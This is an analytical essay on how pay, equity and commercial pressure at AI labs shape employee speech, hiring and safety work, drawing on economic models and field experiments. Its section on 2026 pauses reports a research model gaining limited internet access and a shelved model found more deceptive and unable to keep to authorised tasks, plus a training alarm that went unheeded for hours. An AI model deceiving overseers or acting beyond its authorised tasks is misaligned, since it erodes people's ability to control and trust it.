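He wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't holding back a particular revelation. He said he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. He didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. One participant wondered whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another thought his freedom to speak was clearly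 worth more, because he might go on to lead safety or policy work.

OpenAI later said it would not have taken his shares. But he could not have known that when he refused to sign, so his decision is good evidence that some people will risk most of their wealth to be able to speak. It is weaker evidence of how many would. Most of his colleagues signed, but some of them may have had nothing critical to say.

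A former employee can have money at stake even without such an agreement. Fortune's *'I'm just stuck'* (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher who still held $700,000 of equity in the company after resigning. He told a reporter that he thought the shares were worth less than their official price, even though saying so could make them harder to sell.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were caught in a race because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

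According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and Coxon left two months before that. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. People might otherwise suspect such a motive, since talk of an AI powerful enough to end humanity can impress investors. He still held shares in OpenAI, so his finances weren't entirely neutral, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

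How much he gave up isn't public. Suppose he had a $1 million grant at the spring price, worth about $1.4 million at the listing, that vested evenly over four years. By leaving in September instead of November, he would have lost the first six months' shares, worth about $176,000. He would have forfeited the remaining $1.2 million or so by resigning in either month.

Coxon didn't report any hidden wrongdoing, although Axios called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence about his motives and expectations, but hardly any evidence that shares were keeping employees quiet about wrongdoing at Anthropic.

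While Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, two senior colleagues who had stayed there publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI partly because of commercial pressure. He also said that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

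Owning a stake in Anthropic doesn't seem to stop its employees from talking about extinction. But Anthropic itself has long said that AI could be catastrophic, and investors bought the shares anyway, so an employee risks much more by writing that a particular model is unsafe or that her managers ignored a failed test. Hubinger and Marks came closest to this when they said that nobody has a reliable method of aligning these systems, but that criticism applies to the whole field. Their posts don't show whether anyone at the lab is holding back a more specific complaint.

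### What public critics reveal about everyone else

The public knows about Kokotajlo's and Coxon's concerns because both were willing to lose money, or at least risk losing it, to speak openly. Colleagues who shared those concerns but were less willing to lose money would have gone unnoticed. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and ten of them leave and criticise it. Every combination in this table would produce those ten critics.

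| Researchers with serious objections | Proportion willing to pay for speaking | Public critics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 500 | 2% | 10 |

Counting resignations can't settle whether employees are free to speak, because a company can cite the ten critics as proof that they are, and its opponents can describe the same ten as a small sample of a frightened workforce. Marks's remark about senior staff suggests that worry about AI is common at Anthropic, but people can worry about AI without objecting to how their employer builds it. Many of his colleagues may be very worried and sincerely believe that their lab is the best place to do something about it.

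A change in how much money people stand to lose by speaking would be more informative. If criticism rises when they have less to lose, money was probably keeping some of them quiet. OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 looks like a test of this kind, and Gizmodo noticed that more former employees were speaking out at the time. However, some of the strongest criticism came before the company released anyone. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The scandal had also given former employees an audience, which could have encouraged them to speak even if their shares had never been at risk.

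Vesting dates allow a cleaner comparison. Axios notes that researchers who had resigned over safety from other companies, particularly Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. This is weak evidence, because people who leave for other reasons also wait for their shares. But if shares keep people quiet, the proportion of departing researchers who criticise their lab should be higher just after a large vesting date than just before it. Testing this would require the labs' vesting dates and exit records, along with the researchers' statements, which are public.

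## How high pay changes who joins and who stays

When a researcher who is worried about safety resigns, her replacement may be less worried. Average concern among the lab's staff then falls slightly, even though nobody there has changed their mind. Rapid hiring can have the same effect much faster.

Suppose a lab has 500 employees, 80% of whom are mission-driven, meaning they joined mainly to make AI safe. If it then hires 4,500 more people, 30% of whom are mission-driven, it will have 400 + 1,350 = 1,750 mission-driven employees out of 5,000, or 35%.

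The number of mission-driven people has more than quadrupled, so the lab could do much more safety work than before. But people are also influenced by their colleagues, and the chance that a randomly chosen team of five has a mission-driven majority has fallen from 94% to 24%. Someone who asks for a longer test will now usually be in the minority on her team.

Real companies don't assign people to teams at random. If the newcomers mostly sell software while the safety teams keep hiring people like themselves, the company average is a poor guide to the people who judge risk. The example also doesn't explain why the newcomers differ. A growing lab may run out of people to hire who have worried about AI for years, whatever it pays. To find out whether money changes who applies, researchers have to vary the pay and keep the job the same.

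### Recruitment experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia

In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents for some of the poorest and most violent parts of the country. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied the drive, which advertised different salaries at randomly chosen sites. It offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 sites and 3,750 at 41, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Applicants at the better-paid sites had higher IQ scores and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of public service motivation, which included compassion and belief in social justice.

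That difference is small, since the average applicant at a better-paid site would outscore about 54% of applicants at the others. Applicants also answered the questions in an exam for a job they wanted, and cleverer people may be better at guessing which answers an employer likes. Still, there was no sign in the experiment that higher pay attracted less public-spirited people.

An experiment in Uganda found the opposite. BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers for a small profit. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the earnings advertised in the recruitment leaflet. The leaflet mentioned up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59) in some villages, up to 30,000 in others, and at least 7,000 in the rest (J-PAL, *Advertising Higher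 Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*).

The highest advertised pay attracted about three applicants per vacancy instead of two, but women who had already volunteered in health work were less likely to apply when they saw it. Women who read the high-pay leaflet were also more likely to think that the job was more about earning money than helping the community (about 47%, against 40%). Recruits from the high-pay villages later did fewer of the checks on pregnant women and new mothers that were central to the job. Roughly a third of them quit within two years, compared with about a fifth of the low-pay recruits, a difference of 14 percentage points.

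Some of those who quit may have cared as much as anyone but felt cheated, because the leaflet led them to expect $59 a month and they earned much less. But disappointment can't explain why experienced volunteers stayed away in the first place. In response to the result, BRAC played down the money in later recruitment.

When Zambia's government created a new community health post, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee varied the promise of a career instead of the pay. Recruitment materials in control districts stressed benefits to the community, which made the post look like the informal village health jobs people already knew, according to *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an early version of their paper. Materials in other districts stressed career prospects and drew applicants who were less prosocial on average, as in Uganda. But the difference appeared only among the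 less talented applicants, whom the selection panels passed over. The recruits the panels chose were more talented than those in the control districts and about equally prosocial. They also did the job better, and child malnutrition fell by 25% in the areas they served.

Rewards may also have little effect on who joins. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a study of health services in Sierra Leone, found that financial incentives and community monitoring mattered, but that little change came through recruitment.

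### Why higher pay can attract either kind of person

A simple rule helps explain the conflicting results. A candidate takes a job if

w + v ≥ o

where w is the pay, v is what the mission is worth to her in money, and o is her best other offer. Suppose a lab raises its pay from $300,000 to $450,000 a year.

| Candidate | Value of the mission to her (v) | Best other offer (o) | Joins at $300,000? | Joins at $450,000? |
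|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, with an ordinary rival offer | $200,000 | $400,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Barely committed | $20,000 | $400,000 | No | Yes |
| Committed, with an excellent rival offer | $200,000 | $600,000 | No | Yes |

The pay rise attracts both the second candidate and the third, and whether the lab becomes more or less mission-driven depends on how many there are of each. In Mexico, the higher wage attracted people who had been earning more elsewhere and who were at least as public-spirited as the rest, so it must have attracted a fair number of people like the third candidate.

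Deserranno found that women in Uganda took high advertised earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community, which made the offer less attractive to those who cared most about helping. Bénabou and Tirole described this kind of inference. Most candidates for a research post at a famous lab have already read a lot about the lab, so high pay should change their view of the job less than it would for someone from outside the field.

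Who joins also depends on how employers screen applicants. BRAC's recruiting officer had only two or three applicants to choose from in each place, so she had little room to select for motivation. The Zambian panels had more choice, and by selecting for talent they happened to avoid the least prosocial applicants. A leading AI lab can probably be more selective than either. Its applicants could be much less mission-driven on average without its recruits being less so, provided the lab can tell which applicants care about the mission.

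The rewards in all three experiments were modest. In the Mexican experiment, the higher wage was a third more than the lower one, whereas shares in a successful lab can be worth many times a researcher's salary. At moderate pay, a raise can draw committed people away from better-paying rivals. Once a lab pays more than anyone else, it has already attracted those people, and a further raise can attract only people who would otherwise have refused on principle.

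Such people have a negative v, because they think the work is harmful. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, by Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber, examines this kind of job using labour-market records, surveys and laboratory experiments. It found that work people regard as immoral tends to pay more, and that those who mind acting immorally the least are the most likely to do it. Some safety researchers regard frontier labs this way. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. If people who hold that view turn down jobs there, Anthropic's staff will be less alarmed by its conduct than the field as a whole, even if they are just as afraid of AI.

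Lower pay can attract people who want something other than money. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Scott Stern compared job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers. Offers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research tended to come with lower wages. Comparing offers to different people would have hidden this, because the most able scientists get both more freedom and more money. A lab that paid below the market would similarly attract people with other motives, but they might come for the pleasure of working on the most advanced models rather than for safety.

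### Anthropic's hiring boom

The example of the lab that grew from 500 to 5,000 people is close to Anthropic's actual size, though nobody has measured what proportion of its staff are mission-driven. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* says the company grew from 85 to 300 employees in a single year, apparently 2023. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that it had 4,747 by June 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. Press counts vary a lot. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* put the figure at 3,500 in October, a month before reports of 5,300 at the listing.

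The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Anthropic hasn't published a figure, but Revelio's figure of 146% annual growth implies a similar median. A company growing steadily at that rate doubles in a little over nine months, so half its staff would have arrived in that time even if nobody left.

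Most of these people aren't researchers. Revelio puts engineering at 29% of the workforce, behind sales and marketing (36%) and finance and operations (35%). *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that openings for sales and related jobs were increasing fast across the leading labs. Fore reported that about 90 of the roughly 500 jobs Anthropic was advertising in August were in sales, and just over 60 were in AI research and engineering. The company as a whole could therefore become much less mission-driven while its research teams changed little. Salespeople may object to delayed launches, but they don't decide whether a model is safe.

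The type of technical recruit is changing as well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than they used to. Its managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise, because AI agents do so much of the work. By August, the agents' working hours outnumbered the employees' by six to one. Each person therefore directs more work, so a lab has more to lose from hiring someone who doesn't care how that work turns out.

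Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision. Five unnamed people are a small sample for a company with thousands of employees, and those who left may be more critical than those who stayed. They may also be describing the ordinary effects of size, since a company of 5,000 can't rely on trust the way a company of 85 could. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, called its safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

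Amodei seems to have become less confident about his recruits' motives during 2026. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spent a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture, and that everyone there had faith that their colleagues were working "for the right reason", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, cited one unnamed source who said that by August Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. If that report is accurate, Amodei, who perhaps has the best view of Anthropic's hiring, believed that money was changing who applied.

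### Can an interview question detect motive?

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues. One applicant told Mills they were asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggestions instead of a fixed script. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process while they were there. Posts on Blind, an anonymous website for discussing employers, show that candidates were already getting it in 2025.

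The interview question addresses the right conflict, but candidates now expect it, and those who want the job for the money have a strong incentive to prepare a selfless answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews with engineers from top AI companies. Aline Lerner, whose company sells interview preparation, pointed out that this is a sensible investment if it raises someone's salary by $200,000.

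A numerical example shows how much rehearsal matters. Suppose that 30% of candidates are mission-driven, and consider only those who pass the question.

| How candidates behave | Mission-driven candidates who pass | Other candidates who pass | Mission-driven share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has rehearsed | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| The others have rehearsed | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| The others have rehearsed, and some mission-driven candidates are too frank | 70% | 90% | 25% |

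The question has no effect in the second row and does harm in the third. The third is a real possibility. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. But many people who would vote to shut the company down in an emergency would be unhappy about losing their savings, and a candidate who admits it may be more trustworthy than one who claims not to care.

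The question may still be useful in other ways. Candidates learn from it that the company might one day choose safety over the value of their shares, which could deter a few who find the idea absurd. An employee who later argues for a costly delay can also remind her colleagues that they all said they would accept one.

Past behaviour is harder to fake than feelings about a hypothetical crash. The culture interview also asks about a moral quandary the candidate has faced, and a good interviewer could press for details that a coach can't supply. A history of turning down money on principle would be even better evidence. Because Anthropic does not negotiate over pay, it gives up one chance to see how much a candidate cares about money, although a candidate may bargain hard only because she needs it.

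In its early days, Anthropic asked some recruits about pledging equity to charity. Ivan Vendrov, who worked there in 2022 and 2023, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his, as the founders had. Agreeing to give away money reveals more about a candidate than agreeing with a sentiment, at least if the pledge is binding. But the promise was easier to make when nobody knew whether the shares would be worth anything. A candidate who made it today could look up how much money she was giving up.

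### Who leaves, and who can afford to

Selection continues after people join, because some of them resign, as Jacob Coxon did in September. Fore reported that Amodei also worried about whether the company could keep people who were genuinely committed to its mission.

Unvested shares discourage people from leaving, whatever their motives. They may keep a worried researcher at the lab long enough to influence its decisions, but they also keep someone who has stopped caring and is waiting for her next vesting date. In Uganda, the recruits attracted by high pay quit sooner, so over time their departures would have partly undone the effect of hiring them. A lab that pays people to stay for four years delays such departures, and it may end up with employees who would rather be elsewhere but are hard for others to identify.

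Vested shares have the opposite effect because they make leaving affordable. At Anthropic, early employees have the most valuable holdings, and Nolan reports that most of them came from the AI safety community. So the staff who can most easily afford to leave may also be the most concerned about safety. In the earlier example, if half of the original 500 retired on their gains, the mission-driven share of the whole lab would fall only from 35% to 33%. But the lab would lose many of its longest-serving safety advocates, including some whom newer colleagues rely on to challenge management.

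Rich employees who stay could be especially valuable. Someone who already has all the money she needs has less to fear from being fired, and that she keeps working suggests she finds the work worthwhile. But she may stay because she enjoys building powerful models or being near the centre of events, rather than because she cares about safety.

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* how many employees would leave. Two weeks later, with the lock-up still in force, it is too early to tell. Resignations during 2027 will be more informative, particularly if Anthropic publishes them by team and year of joining. Losing early safety researchers would matter much more than losing the same number of recent sales staff.

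### When a reputation for safety attracts people

A lab known for caution may attract people concerned about safety even while it pays very well. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and within weeks joined Anthropic to do an almost identical job. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took the move as a sign that a commitment to safety was becoming a recruiting advantage. Fortune (2025) reported data from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more likely to move to Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to move to either company.

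Engineers had other reasons to make that move. Anthropic was smaller and growing quickly, so its shares had more room to rise, and it was good at the kind of software many of them wanted to build. The data cover engineers in general and don't record their motives. Leike's case is clearer because he publicly explained why he left, but he is only one person.

Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did, hoping those companies will copy the practice (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). New employees have an obvious reason to give their chief executive a flattering explanation, but the claim is plausible for at least some of them. In terms of the earlier formula, a good reputation raises v only for people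 who care about safety, so it could offset some of the effect of high pay.

One lab may benefit at another's expense. When a researcher worried about safety moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the average level of concern probably rises at Anthropic and falls at OpenAI, but the industry has as many worried researchers as before. The move makes AI safer overall if she gets more done at Anthropic, or if OpenAI improves its practices to stop others from following her. The less careful lab loses a critic to the more careful one if it replaces her with someone less concerned and doesn't change its practices.

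## How commercial pressure displaces safety work

A lab can keep every researcher who worries about safety and still do less safety work by assigning them other work. These researchers may care as much as ever, read the evidence fairly and complain loudly. But if the lab rewards progress on its next model, the hours and computing power spent on that model are not available for safety testing.

### Two tasks and one reward

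The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard version of this argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models mostly gave a worker a single task, so the main drawback of a strong reward was that it made her income depend partly on luck. Their model gives the worker several tasks, some of which are easier for the employer to measure than others. One of their examples is teaching, where test scores are much easier to measure than curiosity.

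A manager at an AI lab can see a researcher's benchmark score go up or a release go out on schedule. The results of a good safety check are often invisible, because the accident it prevented never happened, and a careless check can produce an equally clean report.

Suppose she spends x hours a week on capability results and s hours on safety checks. An hour of capability work is worth 30 points to her because she enjoys it, plus a bonus of b from the lab, which could be money, praise or a better chance of promotion. An hour of safety checks is also worth 30 points to her, because she wants to prevent harm. The lab adds nothing to that, as it can't tell a good hour of checking from a bad one. Each further hour at a task costs her more effort than the last, and hours at the other task tire her half as much. She keeps going at each task until another hour costs her as much as it is worth:

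30 + b = x + ½s

30 = s + ½x

Solving these gives x = 20 + 4b/3 and s = 20 − 2b/3.

| Bonus per hour of capability work (b) | Hours on capability results | Hours on safety checks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Her concern for safety is worth 30 points an hour in every row. With a bonus of 15, she does half as many checks as before, although the lab hasn't discouraged checking. She is working fifty hours a week and is too tired to do more.

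The result depends on the ½, which measures how strongly the two tasks compete for her energy. If it were zero, she would do 30 hours of checks whatever the bonus. If it were negative, so that one task made the other easier, a bonus for capability would increase her safety work. The two tasks may help each other in some AI research. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell and can also make it safer, and the person who trains it may learn a lot about its faults.

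At the other extreme, Holmström and Milgrom consider a worker who cares how long she works but not how she divides her time between a measured task and an unmeasured one. Even a tiny reward for the measured task then leads her to spend all her time on it. They show that if the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work, the employer does best to pay only a fixed wage.

In less extreme cases some bonus may be worthwhile. If luck plays no part in the results, the best one for the employer is

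b = B₁ − k·B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what an extra hour of capability work and of safety work are worth to the lab, and k is the ½ from the example. Suppose an hour of capability work is worth 20 to the lab and an hour of checks is worth 40. The best bonus is 20 − ½ × 40 = 0. But a safety check mostly protects people outside the company. If the lab counts only its own benefit and values that hour at 10, it will set the bonus at 15, and she will do ten hours of checks instead of twenty. Its managers could understand perfectly well that bonuses distract people from safety and still choose a bonus that is too high for everyone else.

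The argument assumes that researchers respond to rewards. Cala and colleagues' corrected estimate showed that financial incentives barely affect performance in field experiments, and a bonus too weak to increase capability work would not take time away from safety. But managers can also displace safety work directly by moving people or chips to a product launch, which leaves safety checks undone whether or not researchers respond to bonuses.

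### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

Workplace injury records provide better evidence that commercial pressure displaces safety work than anything published about AI labs, because American regulators have collected them from thousands of workplaces. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared such records with stock analysts' forecasts of each company's profits. About one employee in 24 was injured or fell ill in years when a company exactly met or narrowly beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 in years when a company missed it or beat it comfortably, a difference of roughly 12%.

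A company that barely meets its forecast is more likely than most to have strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel found signs of that strain in heavier workloads and unusually deep cuts to discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice. Plentiful orders, which could also make a factory busier and more dangerous, are less likely to explain the injuries, because companies that beat their forecasts comfortably presumably had plenty of orders too, and their workers were hurt less often than those at companies that barely met theirs.

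The effect was stronger where unions were weaker and where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums less. So financial pressure seems to harm safety most when accidents cost the company little.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell, and dropped when extra cash came in. Higher injury rates also substantially reduced the company's value. Some firms therefore seem to have cut back on safety even though this cost their shareholders more than it saved.

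Neither study measured what managers felt, but a loss of concern probably doesn't explain these patterns. A plant manager with a loan due probably still cares about her workers but puts off replacing a worn-out machine guard until she can afford it.

AI labs could be more vulnerable than factories in one respect. A factory injury happens to an employee soon after the mistake that caused it, and someone has to record it, whereas a poorly tested model may harm strangers years later without anyone tracing the harm to a skipped test. Such an accident costs the lab little, and Caskey and Ozel's effect was stronger where injuries cost the firm less. On the other hand, AI labs employ large teams of people who took the job because they feared an accident, which factories don't usually do.

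Analysts now forecast Anthropic's earnings, so the company will soon face the kind of target that Caskey and Ozel studied. Its employees can sell more of their shares once it reports its 2026 results, so many will have a personal interest in that report pleasing investors. Researchers could check whether testing periods get shorter in the weeks before a quarter ends.

### Jan Leike and the missing computing power

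In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying the company had prioritized "shiny products" over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune later reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised.

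OpenAI gave its safety team less computing power than it had promised. This is the clearest public example of commercial pressure displacing safety work at an AI lab, because computing power can be measured and the company had said in advance how much it would provide. OpenAI might have made up the shortfall in the remaining three years of its commitment, but it dissolved the team within days of Leike's resignation.

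Gizmodo lists later changes of the same sort, including the February 2026 breakup of Mission Alignment, which it describes as the apparent successor to Leike's team. A breakup is harder to interpret than a shortage of chips, because the members may continue the same research in other groups, perhaps with more influence over products, or they may work on products instead.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. He also said that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. A team that has lost half its members gets less done even if its budget is unchanged, so by then it would have been very hard to separate the effects of displacement, selection and silence.

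### David Robinson's account of the sprint

David Robinson described a shortage of time when he left OpenAI in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that his "former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

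Robinson's account matches the fifty-hour week in the example fairly closely. He blames the pace of the launches and doesn't accuse his colleagues of greed or indifference. According to a Chinese summary of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he wrote that staff were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

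The summary also describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about a model in training but didn't shut it down, and two and a half hours passed before somebody stopped the run by hand. An automatic shutdown is the kind of safeguard that a busy team tends to put off building. OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That helps once somebody has given the order, but in the incident Robinson described, the delay came between the alarm and the decision to stop.

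Robinson blames OpenAI's release method as well as a lack of time. Under this method, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company looks for problems after it releases a model and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as the models get more capable. A lab could follow the same method without rushing. If he is right, giving safety staff another month before each launch would help less than changing which problems the company expects to find before a launch rather than after it.

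He isn't a programmer or a data scientist, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out, and his team's job was to explain the models and their risks to outsiders. The people who write the report for a launch probably see its most hurried weeks, so he is a good witness to that pressure. Researchers on longer projects may have more time, and he has less direct knowledge of how they spend it.

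His change of mind is evidence against crowding out, at least in his case. He was sceptical of predictions of catastrophe when he joined the company in 2023, but took them more seriously after three years there.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. None of that contradicts what he wrote about pace, because a company can spend more on safety every year and still fall behind if its models improve faster than its ability to test them.

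Slowing down alone is expensive for a company with rivals. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, said competition gives a company little incentive to impose safety controls that others don't, which he called "the fundamental dilemma." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to agree in part. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but can't solve the problem without international coordination.

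### When labs did hold back

In the second half of 2026 the leading labs slowed down several times. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In late September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did badly in the company's own alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

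These decisions are evidence that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns. Shelving a finished flagship model wastes money and gives competitors an opening. It also required employees willing to report bad results and managers willing to act on them.

These cases are weaker evidence against displacement. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the work that suffers is work nobody can measure, but a failed test and a model that turns up on the internet are both measurable. A lab might respond well to both while neglecting the slow, speculative research that would have found a problem before any test existed. The commercial costs were also fairly modest, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and its customers waited several weeks rather than months for a new flagship.

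Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a better test because, according to Dario Amodei, no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explained that Anthropic is postponing pretraining until January, while smaller experiments continue. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

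In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The small effect is unsurprising, since other labs keep working and Anthropic's own researchers can use the time to plan a better training run.

Two or three days gives governments and the public very little extra time to prepare, but the estimate covers only when dangerous AI arrives, not how much safety work gets done before then. If 200 researchers each spend 20 more hours a week on security and alignment for six weeks, the company gains 24,000 hours of that work, regardless of when dangerous AI arrives. If they spend those weeks preparing the next run, it gains almost none. Anthropic could show which happened by publishing how it divided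 its staff and computing power before and during the delay.

The delay would be stronger evidence of restraint if investors had hated it, but the shares rose.

### How to tell displacement from crowding out

Suppose two researchers each spend ten hours a week on safety checks, half as many as they used to. Ana has a bonus of 15 points for capability work, and her concern for safety is still worth 30 points an hour. Beth has no such bonus, but her concern fell from 30 points to 22.5 after her lab started paying her for each safety check and then stopped. Ana's safety work has been displaced, while Beth's concern for safety has been crowded out, but a manager who looked only at their safety checks couldn't tell the two cases apart.

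By the equations above, Ana works 50 hours a week in total and Beth works 35. Long hours and missed deadlines are therefore signs of displacement, while a researcher who has spare time but skips the checks has probably lost interest in them. If the lab limits everyone to 20 hours of capability work, Ana goes back to 20 hours of checks, but Beth, who had been doing 25 hours of capability work, increases her checks to only 12.5 hours.

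A lab could try this with researchers by giving a randomly chosen group a few weeks without launch duties and letting them decide what to work on. This would be a longer, more realistic version of Edward Deci's experiment, in which participants had eight minutes alone with the puzzles. In the 2026 pauses, managers stopped the work for safety reasons and presumably told people what to fix, so the pauses probably reveal little about what researchers would have chosen themselves.

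Existing records could help too. If launches displace safety work, testing should shrink as a release approaches and recover afterwards, whereas a lasting loss of motivation wouldn't follow the release schedule. But testing may never recover at a company where the next sprint begins as soon as the last one ends.

Requests for resources are perhaps the best evidence of whether a safety team lacks motivation or computing power. A team that cares and has too little computing power asks for more, as Leike's did, and the refusals leave a record. If a lab sets aside plenty of chips for safety research and its researchers leave them idle, a chip shortage can't explain the lack of work. The researchers might have lost interest, or the lab might have too few people who know how to run the experiments. An auditor could find out which by asking whether the lab had tried to hire people with those skills.

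## What lab employees have said and done

Labs don't publish the records that would distinguish these mechanisms, but since 2023 their employees have signed letters, resigned and talked to reporters, sometimes with a lot of money at stake. Such an action is weak evidence that anyone cared about safety if people who cared only about money would have done the same, and weak evidence that anyone cared about money if people who cared only about safety would have done the same.

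### The 2023 letter to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days.

The employees were partway through selling shares to outside investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She also wrote that, as she understood it, one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter.

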